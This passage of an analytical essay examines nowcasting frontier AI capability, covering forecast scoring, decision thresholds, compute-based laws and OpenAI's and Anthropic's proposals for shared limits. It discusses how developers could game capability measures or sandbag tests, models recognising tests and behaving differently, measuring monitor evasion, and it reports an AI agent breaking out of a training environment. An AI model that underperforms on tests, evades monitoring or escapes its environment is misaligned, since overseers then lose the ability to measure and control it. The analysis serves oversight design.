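The choice of trend accounts for much of the difference. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR had previously estimated, Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours by the end of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, instead puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would give 62 hours. If Cotra's percentiles describe a roughly lognormal distribution, they imply a 6% chance of reaching 62 hours and a 1% chance of reaching 100. The forecast allowed for a moderately faster trend but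 gave little probability to the recent rate continuing.

However, assuming that the fast rate would continue was not an obvious choice in January. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

It may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast properly. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, already contained Cotra's whole range of 15 to 40 hours. A news report on METR's November update gave a horizon of one working week. That would be above Cotra's median but at the 80th percentile, so the original range may turn out to be better than Cotra thought in March. However, Kinniment and colleagues changed the set of tasks for that update.

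A single forecast is also weak evidence of whether someone's ranges are reliable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have 20% of results land above their 80th percentile. Testing the ranges would require many forecasts of quantities that people can still measure when the forecasts come due.

### A fair trial

In a fair trial, nowcasters would publish their estimates, data and code before the results are known. Each entry should include a range for the next frontier model's index value and for its score on several named benchmarks. An independent tester would run the benchmarks, including some private ones that no nowcaster had used, under settings fixed in advance. The organisers could compare the index forecast with the first published value and with the value six months later, to separate forecasting errors from revisions to the index.

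The nowcast should have to beat simple baselines. One baseline assumes that the next record will equal the current one, and another extends a straight line through past records. A panel of forecasters could provide a third. If a model that uses compute, loss and revenue data can't beat the straight line, the extra data are not improving the nowcast.

The trial also needs a proper scoring rule, which means one that gives forecasters the best expected result when they report what they actually believe. Counting how often ranges contain the result is not enough, because a forecaster could always give a huge range. For 90% ranges, a suitable penalty is:

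penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

The table applies this to Fable 5.2's score of 174. The second range is Fable 5's 90% interval, and the last two are invented.

| Forecast for 9 November | 90% range | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's September trend | 164.4–173.9 | 11 |
| No change since Fable 5 | 159.3–165.8 | 171 |
| Same trend with an overconfident range | 166.9–168.9 | 104 |
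| Very cautious range | 150–190 | 40 |

The trend does best even though its range just misses the rounded score. If the unrounded score were 174.5, the trend's penalty would be 21. The organisers should therefore publish results to at least one decimal place.

Nowcasters should also state in advance when they will abandon a trend. If they restart it whenever one record-setting model lands above the 90% band, they will get a false alarm about every three years, since there are about seven records a year and each has a 5% chance of landing there by luck. Requiring two such models in a row would make false alarms very rare if the errors are independent, but would delay detection. For reasoning models, nowcasters using the stricter rule would have had to wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, more than six months after o1-mini. These dates are somewhat optimistic, because Epoch AI's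 band for the slower trend uses data up to February 2025.

The main obstacle is the small number of independent results. Suppose ten frontier models come out during the trial. If a nowcaster's 90% ranges really contain the result only 70% of the time, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten results will fall inside. Weekly estimates would not help much, since 20 weekly estimates of the same unreleased model are all tested against the same result. Twenty benchmark scores for one model are not 20 independent results either, because they depend largely on the same capability.

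Comparing a nowcast with a rival takes even longer. Suppose the nowcast's average error is 2.0 points, the rival's is 2.5, and the difference between their errors varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 1.5. Distinguishing that improvement from luck at the usual 95% level would take about 35 frontier models, or five years of releases at the recent rate. Fifty-six quarters of GDPNow forecasts were not enough to show a compelling advantage over professional forecasters.

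Including models below the frontier would let nowcasters check sooner whether their ranges allow for enough index error, which is one part of the test. Epoch AI's September data contain 58 models released in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Nowcasters could estimate each model's index value from its family, price and first few scores, then compare the estimate with the later value.

A two-year trial would show much less about trend changes, because a new training method can affect many models at once. The ECI data since 2023 contain one clear change of pace, in 2024, and perhaps a second in 2026. The trial might include no such change, and nowcasters could then pass it with uncertainty bands that would fail at the next one.

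## What governments and laboratories could do with a nowcast

A nowcast of frontier capability may be accurate enough for some decisions but not for others, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

### Four uses

Informing the public takes the least accuracy. A standard deviation of 3 index points is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. That is precise enough for most people who want to know roughly how good AI is, but a claim that progress has sped up needs better evidence.

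A company or a government institute could also use a nowcast to decide when to test models more closely. A false alarm would take only a few weeks of the testers' time, so they can reasonably act on weak evidence.

Reporting duties fall on particular companies, which have to hire staff and write safety plans. A nowcast of the industry's frontier can't justify these duties, because it doesn't show which companies have models at that frontier. A regulator would need an estimate for each company, with an error that is small compared with the differences between companies.

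A nowcast must be most accurate when it is used to enforce a binding limit. Enforcing the limit by mistake could stop a company from finishing a valuable model, and the company would probably sue. If the limit isn't enforced when it should be, the company could end up with a model that nobody can monitor.

### From an uncertainty band to a decision

Epoch AI's September trend puts the frontier at 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a government has set a limit of 172, that limit is 3.2 / 3 = 1.07 standard deviations above the estimate. Assuming a normal distribution, there is about a 14% chance that the best model is already over the limit.

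Whether to act on a 14% chance depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed crossing costs 9:

- Acting has an expected cost of 0.857 × 1 = 0.86.
- Waiting has an expected cost of 0.143 × 9 = 1.29.

Acting is cheaper. In general, action is due when the chance of being over the limit exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

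In this example, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. The table applies the same rule to other decisions, using invented costs, and shows the lowest estimate at which each action should be taken.

| Decision | Required chance of being over 172 | Estimate, if standard deviation is 3 | Estimate, if standard deviation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test more closely (a miss costs 9 times as much) | 10% | 168.2 | 170.7 |
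| Impose reporting duties (a miss costs 3 times as much) | 25% | 170.0 | 171.3 |
| Enforce the limit (equal costs) | 50% | 172.0 | 172.0 |
| Enforce the limit only with strong proof | 90% | 175.8 | 173.3 |

The first and last rows are 7.7 points apart with a standard deviation of 3, which is more than six months of progress, but only about two months apart with a standard deviation of 1. Better measurement therefore matters most to a government that has to prove a breach. Disagreement about how bad each kind of error is can matter just as much. Someone who thinks a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would act at a 1% chance of a crossing, or an estimate of 165.0.

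The 14% is probably too low. Epoch AI's band extends further above its central estimate than below it, and allowing for this would raise the figure to about 20%. The estimate also uses no data after 1 September. Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November and had an index value of 174, so a government that acted on the 14% would have been right. One case can't validate the rule, but it illustrates the risk of waiting for a 50% chance when the data are three months old.

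A third option is to test the best model before deciding whether to act or wait. A perfect test would prevent both mistakes, so in this example it would be worth up to 0.86 units, nearly the full loss from a false alarm. Real tests are worth less because they make errors. Still, a nowcast this uncertain is probably most useful for deciding when to get a better measurement.

### Laws that use compute instead

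Current laws mostly use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's original timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

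California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

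Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which poses a problem for these state laws. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so most of those models seem to fall outside SB 53's definition. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov cautions that the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may still exceed the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on compute alone had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

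Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. After that, models as capable as those the law covered at the start could again be trained with compute below the threshold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compares the threshold with leading models, which take about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times as much. McCandlish's figures suggest a much smaller gap, at least for Anthropic. The proposal also applies only to large developers, which partly answers Sacks, depending on how a law defines "large".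 McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

Replacing compute with a capability estimate would remove the drift but create new problems. A company can count training operations itself and knows roughly how many it will use before training starts, but it can't know the model's index value until testers have run enough benchmarks. That value may also change months later when Epoch AI refits the index. A law would have to specify which release of the index applies, or a company could end up breaking the law because of new data about other companies' models.

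Combining compute thresholds with test results seems more practical. Compute could trigger a duty to test before release, and the results could determine any further duties. The AI Act already allows for this. The developer of a model above the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on grounds that include benchmark results. California's technology department, which has to recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 2027, could propose something similar.

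Another approach is to regulate expected harm directly. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An index value can't establish whether a model meets that threshold, because two models with the same general capability can pose very different dangers if one has stronger safeguards or knows more about biology.

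International agreements that monitor large computing clusters have a related weakness. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let companies publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. With 1,600 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. Such a cluster would be much harder for inspectors to spot than one ten times as large.

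### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. Laboratories would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

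Pachocki mainly argues that tests of specific tasks soon go out of date, while perplexity has remained the same yardstick for years. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI research itself could see a similar burst from 2027.

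On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles: the limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that without shared rules, a cautious company falls behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

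The proposal leaves out the level of the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh for a proposal that OpenAI staff described as a starting point, but without a specific limit or someone to check compliance, it doesn't yet restrict anyone.

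Choosing a limit on loss would be difficult. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the rate METR fitted to the period since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, but at the earlier rate it would take 17 months. How soon a limit of 0.70 would stop OpenAI therefore depends on whether the recent acceleration is real. Loss also has no human reference point, so it can't directly express a limit on AI "relative to people". A time horizon could do this better, at least for tasks that people have attempted.

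The companies' figures aren't comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If one model divides a text into 1,300 tokens and an equally good one divides it into 1,700, a loss of 0.77 for the first corresponds to 0.59 for the second, so a minimum loss of 0.70 would stop only the second. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to correct. Mowshowitz thinks comparability can wait, because changes between a company's successive models matter most at first. That is true for tracking progress, but companies would have to measure loss on the same scale to apply a common limit.

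### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December but argued against using loss alone. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss can therefore justify an alarm, but a high loss can't show that a model is safe.

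According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also worries that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

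Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would verify the figures. These measures would support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI.

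As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in criticising OpenAI's measure, but its examples use OpenAI's own data. The two positions differ mainly in how much weight they give to loss, since Pachocki's text mentions "other measurements" and he acknowledges that loss misses what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's post later named one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, though developers can train for benchmarks too.

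A limit based on several measures needs a rule for combining them. Suppose each of three independent measures gives a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real crossing 80% of the time. If one alarm is enough to trigger the limit, the false alarm rate rises to 27%. If all three alarms are required, only 51% of real crossings are detected. A nowcasting model could do better by combining loss and benchmark scores into one probability, with weights that reflect their errors. The ability to evade monitoring should probably be measured separately, because a model that is good at it could be dangerous even if its general capability is modest.

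### The AI Futures Project's analysis

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, analysed a simple version of OpenAI's proposal, in which developers would wait at least a few months before training any model with a lower loss. They concluded that this would be good, but that some alternatives would be better.

Their most serious objection is that research would continue during the pause. Suppose that in one year companies discover improvements worth 10 index points but can't use them because of the limit. Once the limit ends, or someone steals the methods, a single training run could add all 10 points. The researchers call this unused progress an overhang. A nowcast of existing models would stay flat while the overhang grew, so a government would also have to measure research progress.

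Supporters of a limit reply that even a temporary delay gains time, and that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs that gain. Governments could also lift the limit gradually or keep it. Other ways of slowing AI have the same problem. For example, companies that agreed to move computing power away from capability research could later move it back.

A second objection is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI better than any human AI researcher. That AI could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues find this plausible, but they see it as a reason to add other limits later rather than reject this one. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

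Zach Stein-Perlman is more sceptical in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He considers limits on individual models a fundamentally poor way to slow AI, and prefers caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. This doubt applies to any limit that depends on a safety milestone, however well a nowcast measures capability.

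### When developers control the measures

A handful of developers produce much of the evidence for an AI nowcast, and a binding limit tied to the nowcast would give each of them a strong reason to change that evidence. Few people who produce the data behind a GDP nowcast try to influence it. A carmaker doesn't build extra cars to raise the Atlanta Fed's estimate, because one factory hardly affects the estimate and the company would gain nothing from raising it.

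The direction of the bias would also change, because a company close to a limit wants low scores instead of the high ones it wants when selling a model. A nowcaster who had learned to discount optimistic announcements would then correct in the wrong direction.

Developers can influence a measure in several ways:

- They can train for it. Laboratories had explicitly targeted mathematics and programming, the fields behind the acceleration that Epoch AI measured. To stay under a limit, a developer could avoid training on tasks that resemble the official tests and improve the model elsewhere.
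- They can withhold results, or delay a test until after an important decision.
- They can change how they calculate it. According to KIberblick, the best coding agents on one benchmark, SWE-CoWork, pass nearly two thirds of the individual tests but complete only 8 of 101 tasks. A developer could report about 65% to customers and 8% to a regulator, and both figures would be accurate.

Developers could also game pretraining loss. Kaplan argues, and Stein-Perlman agrees, that a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most alternatives, but concedes that a developer could easily deliberately raise it on a particular dataset. It therefore matters a lot which dataset the tester uses and whether the developer knows which one it is.

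### Remedies and their limits

If an auditor measured loss on secret text, a developer could no longer raise the loss on that text alone. Private benchmarks have the same advantage, provided the developer can't read the questions while its own servers process them. They are less useful if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve, so a private test may need to resemble ordinary work.

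Using several indicators makes manipulation easier to detect, but only if the indicators are precise and the developer can't influence them all. Suppose a developer makes a model look 6 points weaker on known tests, and a regulator compares the result with one from private tests. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1, so a 6-point gap would rarely occur by chance. If each has a standard deviation of 3, a gap that large occurs by chance about 16% of the time.

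Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and datasets, and train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer may have hidden. They expect auditors to notice flagrant manipulation. Auditors would find it harder to judge a company that switches to a different training objective for good reasons and gets a worse loss as a side effect. Rules would need to define in advance which changes require a new measurement.

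Auditors need internal access for this. Anthropic planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they could verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

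METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, though they can't check it. Even with access, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

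### Who should publish the figure

The publisher would need access to internal data, independence from anyone with a stake in the result, and a way to protect trade secrets. No existing type of institution is strong on all three.

| Publisher | Access | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a regulator, on the central bank model | Strong if the law lets the regulator demand data | At risk if the same officials set the limits | Strong, but outsiders can't check secret data |
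| Statistical office | Often has legal power to demand answers, but little AI expertise | Usually strong | Strict, and may prevent publication |
| Nonprofit, such as Epoch AI or METR | Public data, or whatever companies agree to share | Free from government, but may depend on companies for access | Set by agreement with each company |
| Government AI institute | Can combine technical tests with secret intelligence | Often answers to ministers who also promote the industry | Strong, but may keep results from the public |

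Statistical offices would face an unusual confidentiality problem. They protect companies by publishing totals and averages across many companies. The frontier is the maximum over a few companies, so publishing its exact value reveals one company's result, and competitors could probably guess which one. An office could instead publish a wide range, or the probability that at least one company has passed a given level. That probability would be enough for the decision rule above and would reveal much less.

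Central banks can also publish a figure without committing their leaders to it. The New York Fed's reports carry a notice that the Staff Nowcast is not an official forecast of the bank, its president, the Federal Reserve System or the committee that sets interest rates. Economists can therefore publish the model's estimate even when policymakers disagree with it, and a large error doesn't become a policy error. An AI regulator could likewise let its staff publish a monthly nowcast while its leaders decide separately whether to order tests or enforce a limit.

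The bank also shares its model's code and a year of past datasets. Outsiders still can't reproduce its figures exactly, because a handful of the series belong to private organisations. An AI nowcast that included internal company data would be much harder to reproduce. Its publisher could release two versions, one from public data that anyone can rerun and one that adds confidential data. A persistent difference between them would show the public how much the confidential data matters without revealing it.
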